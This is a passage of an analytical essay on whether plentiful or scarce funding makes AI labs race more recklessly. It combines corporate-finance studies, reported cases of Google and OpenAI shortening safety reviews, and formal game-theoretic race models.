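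Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton made a different prediction in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). After reviewing research on individuals, groups and organisations, they argued that a threat makes people take in less information and rely on what they already know how to do. Senior managers take more of the decisions themselves, and the organisation tries to save money. This can help if the problem is familiar, but it can be disastrous if the world has changed and the old habits no longer work.

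Rigidity would make a wild gamble less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily make a lab safe. A threatened lab with a firm habit of testing every model might keep testing, but one that usually releases a model every few months might keep to that schedule even after its testers find a new kind of danger. Senior managers who are trying to save money and hearing from fewer people may also miss the testers' warning or decide that the safety team is a luxury.

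### What distressed companies have done

Several economists have checked whether companies in financial trouble really take more risk. Chen and Duchin describe the evidence as mixed.

Assaf Eisdorfer found the best-known evidence for risk-shifting in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008), using 40 years of data on American companies. Healthy companies usually invest less when the future is uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. Eisdorfer reasoned that if owners are gambling with lenders' money, they should like uncertainty, so distressed companies should invest more when markets are volatile. They did, and those investments produced less value. This fits the theory well, but the test is indirect because Eisdorfer inferred the gambling from the timing and value of investments and didn't observe how risky each project was.

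In *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?* (1998), Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan studied 31 companies that had taken on heavy debts in buyouts and similar deals and then struggled to pay. Most were sound businesses with too much debt, which makes them a useful comparison for a lab with a good product and enormous bills. Andrade and Kaplan found no sign that these companies made unusually large or risky investments, but with such a small sample they could easily have missed something that happens occasionally.

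Company pension funds are another test, and in one study struggling employers invested more cautiously. *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (Rauh 2009) found that employers with poorly funded plans and weak credit ratings held more government debt and cash, while those with healthy plans and strong ratings held more shares. The same employers also moved toward safer investments as their condition worsened and toward shares as it improved. Struggling employers had a reason to gamble, because a government agency insures American pensions if the employer fails. They could have put the pension money into shares, kept the benefit if the shares rose and left the agency to cover the losses if they fell.

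Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, measured the gambles directly at 184 American oil and gas companies from 1997 to 2010. The companies had to report their spending on exploration separately from their spending on drilling in proven areas. Exploratory wells failed 26.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for wells in proven areas. Struggling owners should be most likely to gamble in an industry like this, because a well takes at most a few months to drill and a big discovery can transform a company.

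The average company put 32% of its investment into the riskier kind. In the most indebted quarter of the sample, this share was lower by about a fifth of the average. It was also about a quarter below average in the year before bankruptcy, though only 16 companies in the sample went bankrupt.

Companies might borrow more because they already plan to take fewer risks, so Gilje also studied the price crashes of 1998 and 2008. He compared companies that had similar debts beforehand but different mixes of oil and gas, so the crashes hurt some much more than others. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% in the harder-hit group, and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The harder-hit companies then cut their riskier investment relative to the others, by about three-quarters of the average level. This is strong evidence that financial trouble itself made them more cautious about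 exploration.

Another study of the industry, *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020), found that debt made companies hurry to finish wells. From December 2014, oil for later delivery sold for much more than oil for immediate delivery, so it often paid to wait before finishing a well. In data on individual projects at 69 companies, the heavily indebted companies finished early anyway, which reduced the projects' long-run returns. They did this most just before renegotiating their debts. The evidence suggested that a finished well was better collateral and helped them get a new loan.

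This may be the closest parallel to a lab that needs money soon. A finished model impresses investors more than an unfinished one, so a lab might release it before a funding round even if another three months of work would make it better and safer. Like the oil companies, the lab's managers might give up some long-run value to look stronger when they need the money, even if they aren't desperate gamblers.

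### When companies gamble and when they don't

Lenders' control over borrowers explains part of the difference between these findings. In Gilje's study, the companies that cut risk most had more bank debt, shorter loans and stricter loan terms. None of the contracts limited exploration directly, but they did set financial limits, and a company that expected to need leniency from its bank had good reason to avoid risks the bank would dislike.

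In *In the Path of the Storm*, Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019) studied American industrial companies struck by hurricanes, because a storm damages a company's finances without its managers having planned it. Moderately distressed companies moved into riskier and less valuable lines of business, partly by closing safer and better ones, and the researchers report that unusually many of these companies later failed. Highly distressed companies didn't do this, because they had broken their loan terms and their lenders had taken more control.

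Without that control, the pattern might be reversed. *Financial distress and corporate risk management* (Purnanandam, 2008) models companies whose shareholders decide how much to hedge, or pay to protect the company against losses. As debt rises, moderately indebted companies hedge more, because they still have a business worth protecting, while highly indebted ones hedge less. This suggests that companies in the deepest trouble are the most tempted to gamble, and that somebody often stops them.

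AI labs mostly lack lenders of this kind. Their main investors own shares. A venture fund with stakes in many young companies can absorb the failure of most of them if one succeeds spectacularly, so it might prefer the gamble.

A company is less likely to exploit its investors if it will need them again. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* finds that companies' operations became riskier after they issued debt. The increase was larger among companies that never issued debt again and among those with lower credit ratings. Jensen and Meckling had expected something like this, writing that a manager who cheats current investors will get worse terms from future ones.

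Labs have to raise money repeatedly, so they should care about their reputation with investors. This protects the public only if investors expect unsafe models to cost them money, for example through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Otherwise, an investor who would never forgive a default might easily forgive a skipped safety test, particularly if the model sold well.

Managers also respond to how soon a loss will hurt them. An insolvent thrift could attract new deposits and hide its losses for years, whereas an employer whose pension fund loses money may have to put in more cash while it is still struggling. This may be why the employers Rauh studied were cautious even though the government insured their pensions. However, pressure to fill a funding gap can also encourage risk, as supporters of abundant capital would predict. Ioannidou and Pinto found that when regulators gave pension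 plans some relief from this pressure, the plans moved money out of shares and into safer assets, especially if the companies behind them were short of funds.

Finally, all of these studies measure financial risk, which can fall while danger to the public rises. An oil company that stops exploring is less likely to lose its money, but it might also put off repairs to save cash. Research on injuries, accidents and pollution at cash-poor firms is therefore a more direct test. A lab that was short of money could likewise make choices its investors would probably consider prudent, such as canceling its most speculative research, continuing to sell a model that customers already liked and spending less on testing the next one.

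## The case that abundant money speeds the race

People who think abundant money makes labs race can accept that a lab near bankruptcy may act recklessly. But they would point out that the leading labs have mostly had more money each year and have used it to go faster.

### How money raises the pace

Labs spend much of what they raise on chips and leading researchers, and both are scarce. If one lab gets more of them, its rivals have to find more money too or fall behind, so one lab's funding round can make the others feel less secure. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that by late 2025, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta's new superintelligence lab and for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

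Easy money also keeps more labs in the race. When capital is scarce, the lab in fifth place probably has to sell itself or give up on the frontier. When investors are keen, it can raise another round, and the leaders have one more rival to watch. (In some formal models of AI races, adding competitors makes all of them less careful.)

Investors who pay a high price for their shares also expect fast growth. Ignoring any new shares the lab issues later:

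revenue needed in five years = valuation today × (1 + yearly return investors want)⁵ ÷ (valuation ÷ revenue) in five years

Suppose the invented lab, which has annual revenue of $12 billion, raises money at a valuation of $120 billion. Its investors want 25% a year and expect the lab to be worth ten times its revenue in five years. To meet that target, it needs revenue of about $37 billion by then, which means growing by 25% a year. If enthusiastic investors value the same lab at $360 billion, it needs $110 billion, or growth of 56% a year. The higher valuation does have one advantage for a cautious founder, whose side keeps more control because raising $30 billion means selling only about 8% of the company instead of a fifth.

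That control may not be enough. Fortune (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm". He also believes that if one company did so alone, competitors would overtake it and its investors would remove its chief executive. This is Russell's interpretation of their private wishes, so it is weak evidence about what they would do with more freedom.

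Finally, labs tend to take on new obligations when they have spare money. The $36 billion gift from the discussion of runway would leave the invented lab with $48 billion, or 96 months of cash. But if the lab then signs a compute commitment that adds $1.5 billion to its monthly costs, it loses $2 billion a month and has 48 ÷ 2 = 24 months, the same as before the gift. It now needs $48 billion to fund another two years, when $12 billion used to be enough.

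Something like this happened at OpenAI. In March 2025 its *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced $40 billion of funding at a $300 billion valuation, partly to "scale our compute infrastructure". About $18 billion of this was for Stargate, a data-centre project with SoftBank and Oracle, according to the trade publication Capacity. A year later OpenAI told investors that it had secured 8 gigawatts of computing capacity and wanted 30 by the end of 2030, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026).

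### What managers do with spare cash

Michael Jensen, who had helped develop the theory of risk-shifting, later described the opposite problem in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Free cash flow is the money a company has left after funding every project that is worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to have this money, but managers would rather keep it, because running a larger company brings them more power, more senior jobs to hand out, and usually more pay. A company that funds its own projects also doesn't have to convince outside investors that they are any good.

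Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, so oil companies had a lot of cash just as people started using less oil. They kept exploring anyway, although estimates for the early 1980s suggested that each dollar they spent added at most 90 cents of value. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil, for example, bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Gilje found that oil companies explored less when they were in financial trouble. Both findings suggest oil companies are bolder when they have money.

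Jensen thought the problem was less serious at fast-growing companies with profitable projects and no spare cash, because they must keep returning to investors, who can scrutinize them each time. His theory therefore fits Alphabet, which for years paid for its AI research out of advertising profits, better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic. But investors check whether a project will make money, and during a boom they may well prefer the lab that moves fastest.

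Jensen's remedy was debt, since a company that has to pay its lenders can't spend the same money on expansion. A compute commitment also removes managers' discretion over the money, but it commits them to spending it on expansion.

In Jensen's theory, managers with free cash flow spend it on what they care about, whatever their shareholders think. At most companies that is growth, but a chief executive who cared deeply about safety could spend it on safety research that never earns anything. The theory therefore predicts racing only if the people in charge want to build the biggest or most capable lab. Some may want this for reasons other than money, such as believing that the first lab to build advanced AI wins everything.

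### What investors fund when money is easy

Investors also behave differently in a boom. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Start-ups funded in busy quarters, at the 75th percentile for number of deals, had about a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those funded in quiet quarters, at the 25th percentile.

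Investors in a boom seem to choose riskier companies rather than worse ones. Start-ups funded in busy quarters that later went public were worth about $54 million more on their first day of trading than those funded in quieter quarters, and other inventors cited their patents more often. If investors had carelessly backed bad companies, even the survivors should have been disappointing. Many of the same investors changed their habits as the market got busier, and the most experienced had the larger successes.

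Booms may also happen because risky new technologies attract money, in which case the money would not be causing the risk. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to give money to buyout and venture funds together, so venture funds get extra cash when buyout funds raise more. This extra cash still pushed investors toward riskier start-ups, and the estimated effect was larger than their earlier estimate.

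For AI, this suggests that easy money brings in more labs with unproven plans, such as Safe Superintelligence. Some of those plans might turn out to be safer than what the big labs do, and a start-up that goes bankrupt may have hurt only its investors. The study is therefore better evidence that booms add labs to the race than that they make each lab careless.

In a separate paper on what they call financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who expect money to become scarce back less innovative companies. Investors could protect an innovative company by giving it more cash at the start, but this makes the investment less attractive because they can't withhold that money if early results are bad. A lab with plenty of cash can ignore impatient investors, but this also leaves investors who notice something worrying with less power to stop it.

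### Google after ChatGPT

If labs hurry mainly because they fear running out of money, Google should have been the last to hurry. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had offered its own chatbot, LaMDA, to only a small number of people. Employees said the company had been wary of the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but that the chatbot still had a lot of issues, Goldman reported. So Google did wait while it had no popular rival, as supporters of long runways would expect.

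This changed within weeks. Pichai declared a "code red", and Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023. It pushed the employees who check that products are fair and ethical to approve them faster, through a review process called the "Green Lane". A company presentation also described plans to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept, according to a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times.

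Google scores its products on how ready they are for release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told reviewers that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness. One employee who tested the new chatbot, Bard, called it "a pathological liar", and another said that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal note in February asking Google not to launch Bard. Insurance Journal reported that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready. Google released it soon afterwards as an "experiment".

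Gennai replied that it wasn't solely her decision. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Google arguably did face a kind of survival pressure, because ChatGPT threatened a search business worth $149 billion. But that pressure didn't come from a lack of money, and another $10 billion wouldn't have relieved it. Bard's bad advice was also far from catastrophic, so the episode shows that a rich company will lower its standards under competition, but not how far it would lower them with a more dangerous model.

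### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a much more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a lab describes how it built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised to publish this kind of information at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google published a short card 22 days after the release. According to TIME, it published details of specific tests on 28 April, including a finding that the model was significantly better at hacking, though not yet dangerously so.

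Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But days earlier, Google had given the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to reach more people "asap". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British lawmakers signed a letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model, but it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

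Publishing a report late is less serious than skipping the tests, and Google said it hadn't skipped them. But a report that arrives a month late can't help anyone outside the company object to a release. Money doesn't seem to have made much difference here, since OpenAI, which depended on investors, also took 22 days to publish the safety report for its Deep Research tool that February. Google was much quicker with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates that model's card to 18 November 2025, around the day of its launch. Competition was at least as intense by then, so a rich lab can evidently publish a model card on time if it wants to.

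### OpenAI's shorter tests

On 11 April 2025, eleven days after OpenAI announced $40 billion in funding, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, but some now had less than a week for a new model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called this "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

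According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. A former technical employee also called testing unfinished versions of models bad practice. OpenAI said these versions were nearly identical to the final ones.

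Most of OpenAI's new funding hadn't arrived when it cut testing time that spring, which weakens the case that wealth caused the cut. Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts* reports that SoftBank was due to pay $10 billion in mid-April and $30 billion in December, and that the deal depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI may therefore have been worried about its survival as well as its competitors. A comparison with GPT-4 is more informative. When OpenAI gave testers six months with that model, it was a much smaller company with far fewer serious rivals. Its funding and its competition then grew together, and testers got less time, even if the extra money made OpenAI feel more secure.

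In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" of his own and postponed OpenAI's advertising plans to move resources into improving ChatGPT. This looks like competitive pressure, because a company worried only about cash would be unlikely to delay a new source of revenue. But Goldman also noted that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, which would be harder with the second-best chatbot.

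### Whether a crash would restrain the labs

If money speeds the race, a shortage might slow the labs. The campaigner Remmelt Ellen made this case in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, written shortly after OpenAI's $40 billion announcement. Ellen expected a crash to leave executives distracted and short of funds, and so less able to fight off new restrictions. Journalists would turn against the companies, and artists, privacy advocates, religious groups and others who already disliked AI could join forces while the public was angry about the wasted money. Ellen preferred this to waiting for a near-disaster to change people's minds, because by then AI might be powerful enough to be very hard to control.

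The most convincing reply came from a commenter, who observed that a crash doesn't remove the data centres. A lab can quickly cut its spending on research and training, but the cloud companies would still have buildings full of chips that they need to rent out, so computing power would become cheap. If a lab's research budget fell by half and the price of computing fell by 60%, the lab could run 1.25 times as many experiments as before (0.5 ÷ 0.4).

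Ellen called this "a solid point" and added that researchers with cheap chips and no investors pressing them for products might use the time to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Another commenter expected richer companies to buy the labs that failed, and suggested that Microsoft might absorb OpenAI. The trained models would also remain available, since a lab's creditors could sell them or keep running them for paying customers.

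A crash would probably still delay the next generation of models, if those need data centres that nobody has built yet. The delay could be a benefit. But a crash would also cut safety budgets, and Ellen agreed that it wouldn't stop the companies by itself. The plan depended on a political movement being ready to use the opportunity.

### Where the two views part

People who think abundant capital makes the race safer and people who think it speeds the race disagree about what a lab does with extra money. If the lab saves it, its managers have less to fear from a delay. But if the lab spends it on chips and signs contracts for more, its rivals have to respond, and everyone has more to lose by coming second. An extra billion dollars might well pay for three months of testing at a lab that would otherwise close by the summer, but Alphabet, which wasn't going to close, would probably spend it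 on more chips.

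## What formal models say about richer firms in a race

Economists have modeled the race as a game to study what labs might do with extra money. Each lab chooses how much to spend on speed and how much on safety, and the economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no lab would want to change on its own. These models help show when more money would make a race safer, though they can't predict what a real lab will do.

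### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, more teams and more enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival, can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger can also rise when the teams know more about each other.

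Money came into this kind of model later. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) defines a firm's capability as how quickly it could develop advanced AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

To see how money could matter, suppose two labs are racing, and each lab's speed is its capability minus its safety, where safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A lab gets 1 if it wins safely, 0.5 if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Both labs know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's.

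If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.4. The rival then expects almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it expects from losing, so it cuts its safety and wins. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival would have to go down to 0.2 to win, and it already expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing. The leader therefore can't afford to be any safer than this:

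leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity = 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4

In this race, the leader's safety depends more on the gap between the labs than on how rich they are. If investors add the same amount to both labs' capability, the lead stays at 0.2 and the leader's safety doesn't change. If they double both labs' capability, the lead grows to 0.4 and the leader can raise its safety to 0.8. But if they fund only the second lab, and it closes half the gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

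### Why the number of firms matters

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied the effect of resources more directly. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

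If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average, but whether it raises or lowers the risk that AGI then causes a catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Below that value, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, while above it firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

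A firm may race to build AGI even when it expects the race to leave it worse off, because dropping out would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by another firm. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and every firm loses 50 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With two equal firms and a 20% risk of catastrophe, each expects (0.8 × 100 ÷ 2) − (0.2 × 50) = 30. With ten equal firms and a 50% risk, each expects (0.5 × 100 ÷ 10) − (0.5 × 50) = −20, so all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out alone still expects to lose 25 if the other nine continue and the risk stays the same. Dziuda said of such firms that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

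When few firms are racing, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can fund more safety work as well as more speed. A firm that expects to benefit from AGI wants it soon, but once extra resources have brought AGI closer, the firm gains less from speeding up further. It then has more reason to spend on safety to protect the benefit it expects.

With many firms, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. This is probably because each firm would now prefer AGI to arrive later, which gives it some reason to hold back. When its rivals become richer and faster, its restraint delays AGI by less, so it has less reason to hold back and spends more of the money on speed.

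An investment boom could therefore make a race between three labs safer and a race between ten more dangerous. It could also add enough labs to turn a race between three into a race between ten. A crash would leave each lab with less to spend on safety, but it might remove enough labs to make the race safer overall. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

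Nobody knows what the critical number is for today's labs. It presumably depends on how much their leaders expect to gain from winning and to lose in a catastrophe, and neither is easy to measure. Even below the critical number, extra money brings AGI sooner, which leaves governments and outside researchers less time to prepare.

Models differ on whether adding firms makes a race more dangerous. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) found that a dangerous race needs at least two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can be an equilibrium. Polborn also helped write a model with the opposite result. Whether more labs mean more danger therefore depends on how the race works.

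There is more agreement that firms may race even when it is against their own interests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which competition makes firms invest and release AI as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper argues that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe releases, though probably only by labs with enough money to lose.

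In *Racing to Ruin*, whether two firms stop racing depends on how rational each thinks the other is. If both seriously doubt the other's rationality, they race until disaster strikes. If both are rational and confident enough that the other is too, they are very unlikely to race forever. In this model, extra money would help only if it made the firms more confident in each other's rationality.

### When cheaper computing power makes labs safer

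Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, looked at the price of computing power. (This is Mckay Jensen, not the economist who wrote about free cash flow.) Their labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, using these formulas:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

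Safety means the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ describes how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance.

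Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so quadrupling computing power doubles performance. Two identical labs each start with safety odds of 4 to 1. The price of computing power then falls by three-quarters. Each lab keeps its spending the same, so it has four times as much computing power for performance and four times as much for safety. The extra safety work doubles the odds, but the better model divides them by 2^θ.

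| Case | Odds that one lab avoids a disaster | Chance that one lab avoids a disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% |
| After, if θ = 0.5 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% | 72% |
| After, if θ = 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% |
| After, if θ = 1.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 55% |

In the full model, labs can also change how much they spend and how they divide the money. Jensen and colleagues solved many versions on a computer and found that the same rule held for identical labs. Cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is smaller than α/β, meaning that safety work can keep up with the models, and more likely if θ is larger.

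The size of the trade-off between safety and performance, θ, depends partly on the technology and could change as models improve. Jensen and colleagues thought a significant trade-off was probably more likely than a small one. But θ could be low, or even negative, if customers refuse to buy unsafe products. They gave the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe.

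A lower price is also different from a gift of cash. Labs in this model have no fixed budget and buy computing power as long as it is worth the price. If a donor gave one of them $10 billion with no conditions, it would make the same choices as before. This may be roughly right for Alphabet, but it can't be right for a lab that wants to do more safety work and can't afford it.

### Which lab should get the money

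Anthropic's supporters want a safety-focused lab in particular to be well funded. Jensen and colleagues tested this by giving some labs cheaper computing power than others. A very large subsidy to one lab can bring the risk of disaster close to zero, because the lab's rivals can hardly compete and it can spend heavily on safety without worrying about performance.

Smaller subsidies can backfire. If θ is fairly high, a modest discount for one lab improves its models' performance faster than their safety, while rivals are still close enough to be a threat. In an example with two labs, one was twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the subsidy halved the price of computing power. When θ was high, giving no subsidy was safer than subsidizing either lab. Subsidizing the more productive lab was safer than subsidizing the other, because it widened the gap and took some pressure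 off the leader.

Subsidising the more careful lab doesn't always help either. Jensen and colleagues define a careful lab as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the labs disagree strongly enough about how hard safety is, helping the careful one is better. If they disagree only slightly, the subsidy can make things worse.

In another version of the model, the careful lab is the one that thinks a disaster would be worse. In many cases it was then better to subsidise the less careful lab. When the careful lab gets the money, its reckless rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful lab may not be able to make up for this by spending more on safety. The reckless lab feels less pressure if it gets the money instead, and the careful lab doesn't lower its standards much in response.

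This result counts against making careful labs richer, but it depends on what the labs want. The labs in this model care about safety only because they would lose the prize, and perhaps more, in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues noted that a lab that cared purely about safety would behave differently. The argument for funding Anthropic therefore depends on its leaders being unusual in caring purely about safety, or on its lead becoming so large that its rivals stop mattering.

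### Why paying for safety differs from slowing down

A lab can spend more on safety without slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares spending more on safety with slowing down in a model of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In one formal model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, making AI models more capable and doing safety research. The danger rises as the AI models become more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Going slowly allows more safety knowledge to accumulate before the most dangerous AI models arrive, but it also means living with each one for longer. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hoped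 to gain.

When the labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compared this with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their total payoff. Under that rule, the research share falls to 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

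These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of commercial competition so that racing labs would use the assumed 50% of their computing power for research. Gan therefore assumes the speed of the race and uses the model to calculate how much slower the labs would go if they decided together. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

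A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total danger by enough. In equilibrium, the reduction it requires is:

required reduction = (N × r) + (κ × (N − 1) × π)

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less the labs value a payoff that comes a month later. κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In Gan's example, the formula gives (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5), or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

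The first part of the formula is multiplied by the number of labs because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own research creates. The second part comes from the contest, which gives the labs no reason to hurry when they decide together, because delaying every lab by a month doesn't change who wins.

Gan then made every lab spend more of its computing power on safety:

| Safety share at every lab | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
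|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The extra safety work helps, but it also makes capability research less dangerous, so the labs do more of that research and lose some of the benefit. In the model, racing labs that put 25% of their computing power into safety are still far more dangerous than slow labs that put in 5%. If the model is even roughly right, a rich lab can sincerely say it spends more on safety than ever and still be in a very dangerous race.

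The number of labs makes a large difference in this model too. Two racing labs take 27.7 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five take 14.6 months and have an 81% chance. Gan gives each added lab its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among more firms. Gan's version is closer to a boom in which investors fund new labs without taking money from the old ones.

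If one lab slows to the common rule's pace on its own, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. This gives some support to Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone, though a drop of 18 percentage points would still be a very large benefit for one company to provide.

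Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a lab that can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, because they expect its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with the labs' other potential gains, a little restraint by one lab can make its rivals speed up.

### What the White House Accord would change

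Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure these controls work. It also agreed to use an independent auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

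In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still make the labs do more safety work, but even a large increase in every lab's safety share, from 5% to 25%, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would race faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Turning the accord into law would make the checks compulsory but leave each lab free to choose its speed.

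This may be too pessimistic about audits. Gan didn't model what happens when an auditor finds something alarming, and a lab might delay a release if its board and the public knew about the problem. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

Complete openness would slow the labs in Gan's model as much as the common rule does. If every lab immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, however much it spent. In practice, labs keep some research private and publish the rest late, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

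### Where the computing power for safety comes from

A lab that wants to do more safety research has to take computing power from its customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asked which choice harms customers less for the same reduction in danger. The model has one regulated lab and, in place of rivals, a 12-month limit on any delay.

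If the computing power comes from customer service, new models arrive on the same dates, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their service but wait longer for better models. The delay also allows more safety knowledge to build up, although the lab spends longer with each dangerous model.

Where safety research should get its extra computing power depends on how much customers can use once the takeoff period ends and the lab no longer needs computing power for capability research. If customers can then use more than about 63.5% of the lab's computing power, finishing early is very valuable to them, and the extra share should come from customers. If they can use less, a delay harms them less, and the extra share should come from both customers and capability research.

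In Gan's main example, customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally get during the takeoff period. The lab does most of the extra safety work early, so that the knowledge protects it for longer. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. These numbers are also illustrative, since they come from the same scenario.

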